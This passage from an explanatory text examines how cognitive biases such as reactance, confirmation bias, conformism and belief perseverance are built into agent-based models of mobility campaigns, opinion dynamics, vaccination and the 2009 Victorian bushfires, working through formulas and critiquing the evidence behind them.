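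*Don’t touch that dial*, an experiment with about 500 people, measured reactions to changes in a smart thermostat's settings. It varied the language of the message, the temperature, and whether the justification was transparent. The table gives the effect sizes for language and temperature as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once the variation explained by the other factors is removed.

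| | Felt threat to freedom | Anger | Negative thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 13.3% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Temperature | 2.0% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

Language mattered most for the feeling of threat, as Brehm's theory predicts. Temperature had little effect on felt threat but a larger one on anger, probably because people dislike being cold or hot regardless of who sets the thermostat. Anger alone is therefore weak evidence of reactance. Without a transparent justification, negative thoughts were about 0.4 standard deviations stronger and anger about 0.3.

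Negative thoughts can also be fair criticism. The study of sports apps, which was about compulsory running on campus, measured negative thoughts partly by asking students whether their school "did not provide enough exercise facilities". A student at a school with one crowded track might agree without feeling any reactance.

### Why drivers rate cycling so low

In the French survey, drivers rated the bicycle much lower than bus users and walkers did. Adam sees no objective reason for drivers in particular to rate it so low, and suggests that they feel blamed by pro-cycling campaigns and give it low ratings to assert their freedom. Walkers also have conflicts with cyclists, but campaigns don't blame them for how they travel.

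Drivers may have objective reasons for giving the bicycle low marks for practicality and speed. Adam and Gaudou report that 42% of drivers said they couldn't cycle for reasons other than distance, compared with 22% of bus users and 19% of walkers. Drivers also live further from work, and cycling is slower and less practical for someone who would have to ride 15 kilometres.

Ratings of ecology are more useful here because they shouldn't depend on where a person lives. Drivers underrated cycling on ecology too, but so did walkers. Adam suggests that walkers may also show reactance, because they share space with cyclists. This weakens the argument that drivers' ratings are low because campaigns blame them. Cyclists underrated the car more than anyone else, although no official campaign urges them to drive. Rivalry on the road, or choice-supportive bias, could explain the low ratings from both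 drivers and cyclists.

Adam also suggests that reactance may have led some people to call cycling or walking expensive. Five respondents gave walking 0 out of 10 for affordability. Some of them may instead have read the scale backwards, taking 0 to mean that walking costs nothing.

Even without these alternatives, the survey could not show reactance, because it did not record which campaigns people had seen or what they had thought of cycling beforehand. The SWITCH team concluded that it would have to deliberately pressure people and observe how their perceptions changed.

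One way to do this is to ask drivers to rate cycling, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first group gets no message, the second gets facts about cycling in mild wording, and the third gets the same facts in forceful wording. All three then rate cycling again. The table shows invented average ratings out of 100.

| | No message | Mild wording | Forceful wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither message persuades | 40 | 40 | 40 |
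| Forceful wording persuades less | 40 | 46 | 42 |
| Forceful wording backfires | 40 | 46 | 36 |

The experiment needs a group that receives no message. The usual comparison of mild and forceful wording would show reactance in both the second and third rows, but the third is the only one in which the city would have done better to send no message. The experiment should also include people who don't drive. If forceful wording lowers their ratings as much as drivers', both groups may just dislike rude messages.

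The experiment would need more drivers than the 134 in the French survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 400 people in each.

### Writing reactance as a rule

Adam's 2023 paper, *Simulating the impact of cognitive biases on the mobility transition*, includes reactance among the biases that might stop people from changing how they travel. Its online simulators can illustrate how resistance might slow that change, but they don't estimate how many real drivers would resist. Adam was still designing a survey to evaluate the simulators' effect on players.

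The project's later simulators don't include reactance. The team considers reactance a product of interaction, and the GAMA agents don't interact. The NetLogo agents have habits and perception filters, but no attribute that makes them respond to the tone of a message.

A simple way to add reactance is to let the weight in the belief-updating rule become negative. In shorter notation, the rule is

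x_new = x + a(m − x)

where x is the agent's opinion, m is the opinion that the message promotes, and a is the weight.

Brehm's theory suggests what should make a negative. One possible formula, with invented numbers, is

a = 0.2 − 0.5 × importance of the freedom × strength of the threat

with importance and threat both running from 0 to 1. Suppose that Lena rates cycling 40 out of 100, the city wants her to rate it 80, and driving has an importance of 0.8 for her. The city can use a friendly leaflet with a threat of 0.1 or a stern poster with a threat of 0.9. Her colleague Marc also rates cycling 40, but he seldom drives.

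| | Importance of driving | After the leaflet | After the poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.8 | 46.4 (a = 0.16) | 33.6 (a = −0.16) |
| Marc | 0.2 | 47.6 (a = 0.19) | 44.4 (a = 0.11) |

The poster persuades Marc, though less than the leaflet would, and puts Lena off.

The rule gives implausible results when the poster appears repeatedly. Each time Lena moves away, the distance grows, so the next poster pushes her further. After four posters her rating is about 8, and the fifth takes it below zero. A modeller can prevent negative ratings by setting a minimum, but a few weeks of posters would still leave most committed drivers thinking cycling has no merit. A more plausible rule would let the parameter *a* shrink towards zero as people get used to the posters.

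### Opinion models with repulsion

Researchers who study how opinions spread have used negative values of a for a different reason. If people always moved towards those they talk to, everyone in a connected group would eventually agree, which doesn't happen in real societies. Suppose two people hold opinions of 30 and 70. If both have an a of 0.2, the gap between them shrinks from 40 to 24 after one conversation. If both have an a of −0.1, it grows to 48, and to about 58 after a second conversation. Models with this repulsion can therefore produce lasting disagreement and even two hostile camps.

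In these models, a usually becomes negative when the other opinion is too distant or when the agent dislikes the person who holds it, whereas reactance is a response to pressure. The city should make a more modest claim about cycling if the problem is distance, but it can keep the claim and soften the wording if the problem is pressure.

In *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested whether people move away from distant or disliked opinions. Earlier experiments had found such shifts, but some had shown participants an opposing group's opinions together with more extreme opinions from their own group. Those participants may have been moving towards their own group.

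In the first study, 89 students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. For several issues, each student then saw one other person's opinion and gave their own again. On average, students moved further towards the other person the more they had disagreed. According to the fitted curve, a student who disagreed by 50 points moved about 10 points closer, and one who disagreed by 80 moved about 17. Only students who already nearly agreed moved away on average. This is probably a measurement effect, because someone who starts in perfect agreement can only stay put or move away.

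The second study was designed to make participants dislike their partners. One hundred students exchanged opinions by computer with partners in the same laboratory. In some rounds, they first learned whether their partner studied a different subject, had defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which one player can gain at the other's expense), or had sent them an insulting message. They then saw the partner's opinion and later exchanged arguments.

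| After the opinion and the arguments | Ordinary rounds | Rounds designed to create dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the partner | 54% | 54% |
| Did not move | 38% | 37% |
| Moved away | 8% | 9% |

Strong disagreement made students like their partners less, but the extra dislike made no clear difference to how often they moved away from their partners' views. On average, students still moved towards those views.

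These results are a serious problem for models in which ordinary disagreement drives people apart. Some of the movement towards distant opinions may be noise, since a student whose first answer was extreme by chance will tend to give a more moderate one later. But this noise is unlikely to hide a large movement away from distant opinions.

Modellers can still argue that repulsion occurs when feelings are stronger. The attempt to make students dislike their partners had little success. They still rated them 57 out of 100 for likeability, compared with 60 in ordinary rounds, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Political opponents may dislike each other far more. The experiments also provide little evidence about reactance, because Takács and colleagues deliberately excluded perceived threats, and nobody told the students what they had to think.

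A modeller can also explain lasting disagreement without repulsion, by setting a to zero for distant opinions. Two camps that ignore each other will never agree, but they won't move further apart either, so evidence of a growing gap would count against this simpler rule. The gap could still grow without repulsion, though, if people listen to more extreme members of their own camp.

### Campaigns, bans and mandates

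If a city runs a campaign for cycling and the number of drivers stays the same, the simplest explanation is that the campaign persuaded nobody. Habit could also explain it, since people may think better of cycling and still drive. A modeller needs to include reactance only if there is evidence that some people responded by driving more or thinking worse of cycling.

A campaign can push some people away without changing the average. Suppose all drivers in two towns rate cycling 40. A campaign changes no one's rating in the first town, but in the second it moves half the drivers up to 46.4 and half down to 33.6, so both averages stay at 40. Softer wording might help in the second town, but there is no reason to expect it to help in the first. A modeller who knows only the averages can't tell the towns apart, so she should ask for individual ratings from before and after the campaign.

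**Bans** take a freedom away altogether, so reactance should be strong, but it may not affect traffic while the ban lasts. If the city closes its centre to cars on Sundays and enforces the closure, even drivers who resent it have to find another way in. Reactance matters if the modeller wants to predict how many people will break the rule, vote against it, or drive more once it ends. Adam cites research in which restrictions on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic increased people's desire to go out, but people who have spent weeks at home may want to go out even if they never resented the rules.

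**Mandates and charges** can meet resistance for reasons other than reactance. Adam mentions the French protests against petrol taxes and new road tolls. A driver can oppose a toll simply because it costs money. If the city returned the toll money to residents in equal shares, opposition based on cost should fall, especially among people who drive little. Any remaining opposition among drivers who got back more than they paid would be better evidence of reactance, though some of them might doubt that the refunds would last.

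## Confirmation bias in models of group learning and vaccination

A driver may reject what a city tells her about cycling because it contradicts what she believes, even when nobody puts pressure on her. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) lists three ways people protect their political views: they choose information that suits their side, remember it better, and judge it less harshly. The models in this section leave out memory and represent harsh judgement as either ignoring unwelcome evidence or giving it less weight.

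### Search, acceptance and weighing

Suppose 100 commuters believe that a bicycle ride takes 24 minutes when it takes 16, and each would cycle if she thought it took less than 21. An unbiased commuter who hears the true time moves her estimate halfway towards it. Confirmation bias could slow this learning in three ways.

- **Selective search:** each day there is a one-in-five chance that she asks a cyclist. Otherwise she asks nobody.
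- **Selective acceptance:** a cyclist tells her the true time every day, but there is only a one-in-five chance that she believes it.
- **Biased weighing:** a cyclist tells her every day and she always takes it into account, but she moves only a tenth of the way.

Under all three rules, the average estimate falls to 20.7 minutes after five days. The number of people who would cycle still differs between the rules, as does the effect of sending everybody a leaflet with the true time instead.

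| | Would cycle after five days | Would cycle after one leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Selective search | 67% | 100% |
| Selective acceptance | 67% | 20% |
| Biased weighing | 100% | 0% |

A leaflet informs people who don't ask, but it does little for people who don't believe what it says. If people weigh evidence in a biased way, the city has to keep repeating the information. The "confirmation bias" in SWITCH is a different mechanism, which raises an agent's rating of its usual mode of transport.

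### Two studies of the death penalty

In the classic experiment on how people judge unwelcome evidence, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 48 Stanford students with strong views on the death penalty, half of them in favour. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, together with criticisms of each. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people. All figures below are on scales from −8 to 8.

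| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

People clearly preferred the study that agreed with them. The last row also suggests that the same evidence drove the two sides further apart, but this is much less certain. Participants estimated how much their own views had changed, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes before and after has found such polarization. Everyone in the original experiment also read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which studies people read, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.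 *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up by Kuhn and Lao, concludes that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.

A low rating doesn't show that a person ignored the study, because people can criticize a study and still learn from it. A low rating can also be reasonable. For example, someone who has often timed her walk to work at 48 minutes should doubt a study that says it takes 10. The experiment therefore gives a modeller some reason to make unwelcome evidence less convincing to agents, but little reason to make it push them the other way, as it does in the opinion models with repulsion.

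### Groups that learn from each other

Gabriel and O’Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, simulate groups whose members have to find out which of two options is better. Option B succeeds 50% of the time and option A 49.9%. The agents learn by Bayesian updating, which means revising their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In this model, that comes down to counting:

estimated success rate = successes / (successes + failures)

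Suppose Lena can take either of two bus lines. She remembers four trips on line A, three of them on time, and four on line B, two of them on time. Her estimates are 75% and 50%, so she takes line A. A colleague then reports that line B was on time on 8 of 10 trips. This raises her count for line B to 10 out of 14, or 71%, which is still below line A's 75%. If another colleague reports 9 out of 10, the count becomes 19 out of 24, or 79%, and she switches. New reports change a firm belief less: if Lena had started with 40 trips on line B, 20 of them on time, the first report would have raised her estimate only to 56%.

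Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. Every agent tries the option with the higher estimate 1,000 times.
2. The agents share their results with the whole group.
3. Each agent adds its own results to its counts.
4. For each result from somebody else, the agent decides whether to accept it, and adds it only if it does.

Confirmation bias enters at the last step, as selective acceptance. The chance of accepting a result is

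p_accept = λ^t

where λ is how probable the agent thought exactly that result was, and t is its intolerance. For *s* successes in *n* tries, and an agent that has counted α successes and β failures,

λ = C(n,s) × B(α + s, β + n − s) / B(α, β)

Here C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose *s* tries out of *n*, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software can calculate. With two on-time trips out of four, Lena puts the probability of exactly 8 out of 10 at about 9%. If t is 0.5, she has a 31% chance of accepting the report. With 20 on-time trips out of 40, that chance is 24%. If t is 0, she accepts every report.

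In the model from Gabriel and O'Connor's 2024 paper, *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, every group eventually agrees on one option. Groups agreed on the better option more often as intolerance increased, up to 0.75, the highest value they tried. At an intolerance of 0.25, randomly connected groups of 4 agreed on the better option 76% of the time, compared with 95% for groups of 9 and 99.7% for groups of 25.

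The bias helps because the agents can recover from only one of the two possible mistakes. If they overrate option A, they keep trying it and learn that they were wrong. But if a run of bad luck makes them all give up on option B, nobody produces the results that would correct the error. Such runs are common, because B produces only one more success than A per 1,000 tries on average, while chance typically moves the result by about 16. Agents that reject some bad results about B take longer to abandon it, which gives the group more time to discover that it is better.

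However, confirmation bias makes groups slower to agree. All unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, but at an intolerance of 0.75 some still disagreed after 30,000. The bias also helps little when the problem is easy. If option A succeeds 47.5% of the time, nearly every unbiased group gets the right answer anyway.

A stronger bias does harm. In another version of the model, agents discard every result whose probability is below a threshold. Supporters of A may then never accept the evidence for B, and the group can split permanently into two camps. A mild threshold made little difference or helped slightly, but a strict one left fewer agents with the right belief. *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020) describes a model where biased agents stop listening to some of the others. In that model too, above a certain strength of bias, some agents become isolated and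 the group can no longer agree.

The difference between a small chance of accepting evidence and no chance at all matters only in the long run. If a modeller stops the simulation early, both versions show a divided group. Someone who wants to predict opinions five years ahead needs to know how many rounds that is, but a round in the model has no defined length in real time.

### Confirmation bias or just less listening?

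When tests are large, the acceptance rule makes agents ignore most of the results they hear about, whether or not those results fit their beliefs. A test of 1,000 tries has 1,001 possible results, so each one is improbable. Even an agent that is certain an option succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only 2.5%. With an intolerance of 0.25, the agent accepts this result, the one it most expects, 40% of the time. It accepts a surprising 532 successes 24% of the time.

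This matters because communicating less can have the same benefit on its own. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* cites earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which groups with fewer connections agreed on the truth more often. One exercise in the 2026 chapter fits this explanation. With 10 tries per test instead of 1,000, each result is more probable, so agents reject fewer results and the bias helps less. A useful control would be a group of agents that reject the same share of results at random.

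Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a rule that depends more directly on whether a result agrees with what an agent already believes. The agent considers only which option a result supports, and accepts the result with the probability it gives to that option being better, raised to the power t, its intolerance. With an intolerance of 0.5, an agent that is 80% sure B is better accepts 89% of the results that support B and 45% of those that support A. More bias still led to better group decisions, so the finding doesn't depend on the odd behaviour of the original rule.

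It is unclear how far the advice to communicate less applies to other problems. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), fully connected and hierarchical groups of simulated agents improved their accuracy the most, while groups with few connections improved more gradually. This could be consistent with Zollman's findings, because well-connected groups can learn faster at first and still be more likely to settle on an error. In a talk on a newer model, Zollman reported that biased scientists can outperform unbiased ones, but that small changes in who talks to whom can make the same community "abysmal".

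Gabriel and O'Connor do not include selective search in either version of their model, but they suggest adding it by letting each agent favour contacts who have recently tested the option that agent prefers. This may change the outcome. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that chose their own contacts formed opposing camps, but a single camp dominated when the researchers gave them a random or fixed network.

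### The same bias as two learning rates

Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, tested the group benefit with biased weighing. Their agents also choose between two options and see everyone's results, but they accept every result. A success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, and each agent revises an option's value with the same belief-updating rule that Lena used for the bicycle's speed. The weight, here called the learning rate, is higher for welcome results, which are successes of the option the agent has just chosen and failures of the other. In a typical run, it was 0.15 for welcome results and 0.05 for unwelcome ones, a ratio of 3. In groups, each agent averages these revisions over all members.

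Suppose the options succeed 60% and 40% of the time, so their true average values are 0.2 and −0.2. Agents choose with some randomness, so an unbiased agent that has learned these values picks the better option about 83% of the time. A biased agent that prefers the better option overestimates the difference, valuing the two at about 0.64 and −0.64, and so picks the better one more than 99% of the time. But with learning rates of 0.18 and 0.02, an agent that starts out preferring the worse option can come to value it at 0.71 and the better one at −0.71, and keep choosing the worse one.

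Bergerot and colleagues found that moderately biased groups earned more than unbiased ones in most conditions, and that the best ratio was between 2 and 3. But when both options usually succeeded, bias harmed groups of fewer than four agents, and strong bias harmed them more. The table shows how often an agent chose the better option after 1,000 trials, when the options succeeded 90% and 70% of the time.

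| | Unbiased | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 2 | 85% | not given | 69% |
| Groups of 5 | 84% | 95% | 87% |

So some bias can help a group and too much can hurt it under both rules, but the benefit arises for different reasons. Gabriel and O'Connor's groups benefit because they keep trying both options for longer, while Bergerot and colleagues' agents benefit in large part because they stick more firmly to the option they prefer. Those two effects could work against each other in a group that has to adapt to change. If a city improves its bus service, agents with exaggerated opinions of the car may be slow to notice the improvement.

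### Vaccination with two opinions

In the models so far, the agents' choices don't change how good the options are, but the more people get vaccinated, the lower the risk for everyone else. *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* (Voinson, Billiard and Alvergne, 2015) combines a model of an infection with a model of opinions. It divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected, immune through vaccination, or immune after an infection, and divides each of these groups into supporters and sceptics of vaccination. Equations describe how fast people move between the resulting eight groups, so the model has no individual agents.

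Everyone knows how many people the infection and the vaccine have recently harmed, and gradually forgets. If C_I and C_V are these remembered numbers, susceptible people get vaccinated at the rate

v × e^x / (1 + e^x), with x = μ × C_I − μ′ × C_V

where v is the maximum rate. Confirmation bias is in the weights. Supporters give harm from the infection a weight (μ) of 1 and harm from the vaccine a weight (μ′) of 0.5, and sceptics do the reverse. This is biased weighing, though the original abstract described it the wrong way round, as Voinson, Billiard and Alvergne (2016), in *Correction*, point out.

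The formula works almost like a switch, though it looks gradual. When 500 of the roughly 1,000 simulated people are vaccinated, C_V settles at 70 with typical settings. The table shows how fast people then get vaccinated, as a share of the maximum rate.

| Remembered harm from infection (C_I) | Supporters | Sceptics | Everyone, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
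| 80 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 150 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Between 35 and 140, then, vaccination depends almost entirely on how many supporters there are.

People also change their opinions. Supporters become sceptics at the rate

ω × e^y / (1 + e^y) × c_n, with y = C_V − C_I

and sceptics become supporters by the same formula with the two harms swapped. Here ω is the maximum rate, and c_n is the pull of the sceptics' numbers. It represents the model's other bias, conformism, which means adopting the most common opinion:

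c_n = a_n × [1 + D × (2a_n − 1) × (1 − a_n)]

where a_n is the share of sceptics and D is the strength of conformism, set at 0.7. If 80% of people are sceptics, their pull is 0.87 and that of the supporters is 0.13, so the majority attracts slightly more than its share.

The opinion formula doesn't contain the weights μ and μ′, so people are biased in judging the harms when they decide whether to get vaccinated, but not when they form opinions of vaccines. This is a strange way to model confirmation bias, which is supposed to protect beliefs. If the weights applied to opinions too, large numbers of supporters would start turning into sceptics only once harm from the vaccine was twice the harm from the infection. Voinson and colleagues did not test that version.

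### Waves of vaccination

The results depend on the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. If R₀ is below 1, everyone becomes a sceptic and few people get vaccinated. In the main set of simulations, sceptics disappear when R₀ is above 4. Vaccination coverage is then high, but the infection spreads too quickly to die out. Between these values, coverage can rise and fall in waves. As more people get vaccinated, more report side effects, so scepticism grows and vaccination slows. The infection then returns, which leads people to favour vaccination again.

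There were no waves without confirmation bias. A larger difference between the weights made the waves higher and less frequent. Conformism couldn't produce waves by itself, but it made existing ones slower and larger, because a rare opinion needed more time to spread. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* finds a similar resistance to change in a model of 100 people. Differences soon disappeared when people adopted the average opinion of those they met, but more of the polarization remained when they followed the popular opinion.

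The version without bias gives both harms the same weight for everyone, rather than modelling people who choose what is best for themselves. Since supporters and sceptics have the same maximum rate of vaccination by default, they behave identically, and opinions no longer affect who gets vaccinated. The waves might therefore come from any rule that makes sceptics behave differently, such as one in which they always get vaccinated at half the supporters' rate. Testing that rule would show whether the bias is necessary for the waves.

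Real waves of vaccination are also weak evidence for the bias. Voinson and colleagues mention an earlier model by d'Onofrio and others in which people's memory of past harm produced waves without any cognitive bias. The survival of the infection is weak evidence too, since models of self-interested people who rely on others to get vaccinated also predict it. Voinson and colleagues criticize those models for failing to explain the eradication of smallpox, but infections are never eradicated in their own model either.

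### What came from data

Both teams took the idea of the bias from experiments but made up its strength. Gabriel and O'Connor chose the intolerance values, the success rates and the number of tries to make the problem hard enough to be interesting. They present their result as a possibility and leave open whether it applies to real groups. Voinson and colleagues cite a study that gave the same information to parents who had vaccinated their children against whooping cough and parents who hadn't, after which each group became more committed to its view. The study supports a bias in opinions, but their model has no bias there, and the study doesn't provide the model's weights of 1 and 0.5.

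Some other assumptions in the vaccination model would be hard to defend for a particular disease. With the default settings, an average life lasts one unit of time and an infection would last ten, whereas measles lasts only weeks. As a result, only about 9% of infected people in the model recover before they die of something else. A vaccinated person generates 0.7 reports of side effects per unit of time, compared with 1 for an infected person, and the waves appear only when harm from the vaccine is large enough. Voinson and colleagues wanted general insights rather than a forecast, and a health department couldn't use the model to predict the next vaccine scare.

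Newer models fill some of these gaps. *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (2026) calibrates a joint model of opinions and infection with Italian COVID-19 data, and uses a sample of social media posts to estimate how people perceived the risk. In *Opinion-Driven Vaccination and Epidemic Dynamics on Heterogeneous Networks* (2026), people respond to their contacts and to the risk around them, whereas everyone in the 2015 model has the same information and can infect anyone else. This difference could change the waves considerably, because sceptics who mostly know each other might have an outbreak while people elsewhere in the country see little reason to worry.

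### Overestimating punishment

A bias can also help a group by getting people to cooperate. In *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem*, Anagnou, Salge and Lewis (2025) consider communities that share a resource, such as an irrigation system. Members can contribute to its upkeep, contribute and also monitor others, or use the resource without contributing and risk punishment. Nobody wants to contribute until there are enough monitors, so the institution may never get started.

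In the model, 20 people share the resource, contributing costs 1 point, and each monitor makes five checks. The expected punishment for a free rider is

5 × (number of monitors / 20) × 1 point

With four monitors this is exactly 1 point, so a fifth monitor is needed to make contributing the better choice (ignoring the small part of a person's contribution that she gets back). Three monitors are enough if everyone overestimates the punishment by half, and six are needed if everyone underestimates it by a quarter. The overestimate only has to last until the fifth monitor joins, because from then on contributing is the better choice even for people who see the risk accurately. Unlike confirmation bias, this misperception is fixed, and people in the model can't correct it by getting away with free riding.

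Anagnou and colleagues also report that errors help when they are unbiased across the group. In one simulation, people multiplied the expected punishment by anything from 0.25 to 4, with as many multipliers below 1 as above. But these errors don't cancel out. If the multipliers are spread evenly on each side of 1, they average about 1.56, so the group overestimates the punishment by slightly more than in the deliberately biased version. When the researchers instead added or subtracted a random amount, the community became more likely to switch suddenly in either direction, and an institution that had started this way could also collapse.

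## Bushfire: from survivors' statements to rules for simulated residents

In the models of group learning and vaccination, the biases came from experiments and their strengths were invented. In *The role of cognitive biases in reactions to bushfires*, Arnaud, Adam and Dugdale (2017) looked for biases in what people did during a real emergency, the bushfires that killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria in 2009.

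### A policy with two options

Most of the victims died on Saturday 7 February, when the temperature in Melbourne reached 46.4°C and the wind grew to storm force. The state's policy was "Prepare, stay and defend or leave early". Residents could defend a well-prepared house or leave long before the fire arrived, but were not supposed to leave at the last minute.

Most people were never likely to evacuate in time, although according to Arnaud and colleagues the emergency services expected them to. In a survey cited in Dugdale and Lemiale's *Citizens' behaviours related to smoke in bushfires and their implications*, half of the respondents intended to stay and defend, 21% to leave, and 26% to wait and see. Kissane's *Plea for a revolution* reports that researchers had warned Victoria's Country Fire Authority in 1999 that only a minority of people followed either option, defending or leaving,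 and that many would probably wait and see.

The 2009 Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Final Report* (2010) found that the policy tended to assume people had a fire plan and knew what to do. Many didn't, yet warnings told them to follow their plans instead of giving specific directions. *Review of fatalities in the February 7, 2009, bushfires* (Handmer, O'Neil and Killalea, 2010) examined all 172 civilian deaths. Of those who died, 58% had made no preparations by early afternoon, and the fire took at least 30% by surprise. Only 9% had received a warning directly from an official, though friends, relatives or neighbours had warned nearly all of them. The review also found that 44% were under 12, aged 70 or over, or had a disability or other condition that could have made it harder to survive. A simulation therefore needs residents who lack information or can't move quickly, whether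 or not it includes biases.

### From a dangerous moment to a bias

The Royal Commission published statements from 100 witnesses. Arnaud and colleagues read 30 of them and set aside half because they didn't specifically describe the events of that day. In the other 15, they looked for situations where someone was in danger, identified the decision that led to each one, and asked which known bias could explain it. For example, one man stayed outside to water his roof while embers fell around him and his wife shouted at him to come in. Arnaud and colleagues attributed his decision to optimism bias, which makes people underestimate a risk when they face it themselves.

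Other cases were harder to classify. Brett Savage stayed to defend his property although his partner repeatedly told him to leave and a firefighter friend phoned to describe what would happen if he stayed. He fought the fire for a while, then had to evacuate while it was still burning. Arnaud and colleagues found five biases that could explain his decision. The last column of the table shows how we might tell them apart.

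| Possible bias | Why he stayed | What we would expect if this were the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism | He was slow to revise his belief that he was safe | Each warning would make him a little less sure |
| Belief perseverance | He clung to that belief despite strong evidence | The first few warnings would have no effect |
| Anchoring | He was committed to his original idea of defending the house | If he had first planned to leave, he would have left |
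| Optimism | He thought that others would be at risk there, but not him | He would tell a neighbour in the same position to leave |
| Overconfidence | He trusted his own judgement more than his partner's or his friend's | He would ignore their advice on other matters too |

We can't tell from the statement which of these expectations is correct. Savage may not have been biased at all. Under official policy, defending a house was a reasonable choice, and he may have cared enough about his property to accept the danger.

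Arnaud and colleagues found three types of bias most often: biases in updating beliefs, biases in estimating probabilities, and biases of affect, which lead people to protect something they love at the expense of their safety. They kept two belief biases and one probability bias:

- **Neglect of probability** means treating unlikely events as impossible, or as much more likely than they are if they would be very good or very bad. As Arnaud and colleagues use the term, it also includes underestimating medium and high probabilities.
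- **Belief perseverance**, which they also call the Semmelweis reflex, means holding on to a belief in the face of evidence against it.
- **Illusory truth** means finding a statement more believable the more often one hears it.

They chose these three partly because the same programming tools could represent all of them and because they suited agents that reason with beliefs. No bias of affect met these conditions, so the model has none, which is a serious omission. Four members of one family died because they couldn't agree to leave. The husband wouldn't leave his parents, his mother wouldn't leave his father, and his father refused to go. A model of how people judge warnings can't reproduce this, since someone may know exactly how dangerous it is to stay and still not leave the others behind.

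### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Arnaud and colleagues designed their rules for BDI agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true. Each has a probability from 0 to 100, and the probabilities of a belief and its opposite add up to 100. Desires are goals, and they can conflict, as when someone wants both to defend the house and to flee. Intentions are what the agent has committed to doing, so they must be consistent with one another.

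One of the witnesses, John Benett, felt a north wind all afternoon and was certain that no fire could reach him from the west. At 3 pm a friend phoned to say that one was coming from the west, but he ignored the warning, and two hours later the fire surprised him. As a BDI agent, he has these attributes:

- **Beliefs:** the house is safe (100), and fire travels with the wind (100).
- **Desires:** to be safe and to defend the house.
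- **Intentions:** to watch the side the wind is coming from, and to defend the house if a fire approaches.

Arnaud and colleagues use this case to illustrate belief perseverance. However, an agent that watches only the north side will miss a fire from the west even without that bias. The bias is needed only to explain why the resident ignored the phone call.

### The three rules in numbers

Together, the three algorithms process a message such as "a fire is coming" as follows:

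1. The agent adds one to the number of times it has received the message.
2. If it has no belief on the matter yet, it adopts the strength of the message, from 0 to 100, as its belief and stops there.
3. If it is certain that the message is false (a belief of 0), it ignores the message until it has heard it often enough. This is belief perseverance.
4. Otherwise, it multiplies the strength of the message by the number of times it has heard it and adds the result to its belief, up to a maximum of 100. This is illusory truth.
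5. It then adjusts the new belief for neglect of probability. A small probability becomes 0 if the consequences seem unimportant, and rises sharply if they seem terrible or wonderful. A medium or high probability falls.

Suppose an agent's belief that a fire is coming is 30, and the agent hears a warning of strength 20 for the third time. Step 4 gives 30 + 3 × 20 = 90. Step 5 then lowers this figure, but Arnaud and colleagues don't specify by how much, what counts as a small probability, or how many repetitions are enough to overcome certainty. For the examples below, let step 5 lower medium and high probabilities by a tenth, so that 90 becomes 81. Let "small" mean below 20, and let ten repetitions be enough.

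With these settings, the rules produce some strange results. An agent that hears a rumour of strength 10 starts with a belief of 10, which rises to 27, 51, 82 and 90 as it hears the rumour four more times. Under the updating rule in which Lena moves part of the way towards the evidence, repeating evidence worth 10 would never take her belief above 10. Illusory truth should raise belief somewhat, but here five hearings of a barely credible rumour make the agent almost certain.

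An agent that is sure there is no fire ignores nine warnings of strength 20. The tenth adds 10 × 20 = 200 points, so its belief jumps from 0 to the maximum of 100, which step 5 lowers to 90. A real resident is unlikely to be completely unmoved by nine warnings and almost fully convinced by the tenth.

Agreement can also make an agent less certain. If it is 100% sure that its house is safe and a neighbour agrees, the belief stays at 100% in step 4 but falls to 90% in step 5. The opposite belief, that the house is in danger, rises from 0% to 10%. Belief perseverance applies only to beliefs held with complete certainty, so the agent will now listen to warnings it would have ignored before the neighbour spoke.

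The rule for small probabilities can also make an agent much less worried when evidence of a fire gets slightly stronger. If the rule multiplies the probability of a dreaded event by four, a probability of 19 becomes 76, but a probability of 20 counts as medium and falls to 18. Prospect theory, which Arnaud and colleagues cite for part of this rule, avoids such jumps with a smooth curve.

A programmer could fix these problems by using smooth curves and limiting the effect of repetition. But Arnaud and colleagues had not implemented or tested the algorithms when they published them, so they had no simulated residents whose odd behaviour might have revealed the problems.

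The rules also don't fully explain the cases that illustrate them. Peter Brown listened to ABC radio all day and heard the announcer repeat that the station had the most up-to-date information. Since he heard no warning for his area, he concluded that his family was safe. Repetition may have increased his trust in the station, but his mistake was to treat the lack of a warning as evidence of safety. The algorithms respond only to messages, so they would need another rule to represent that inference.

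### A simulation based on the same fires

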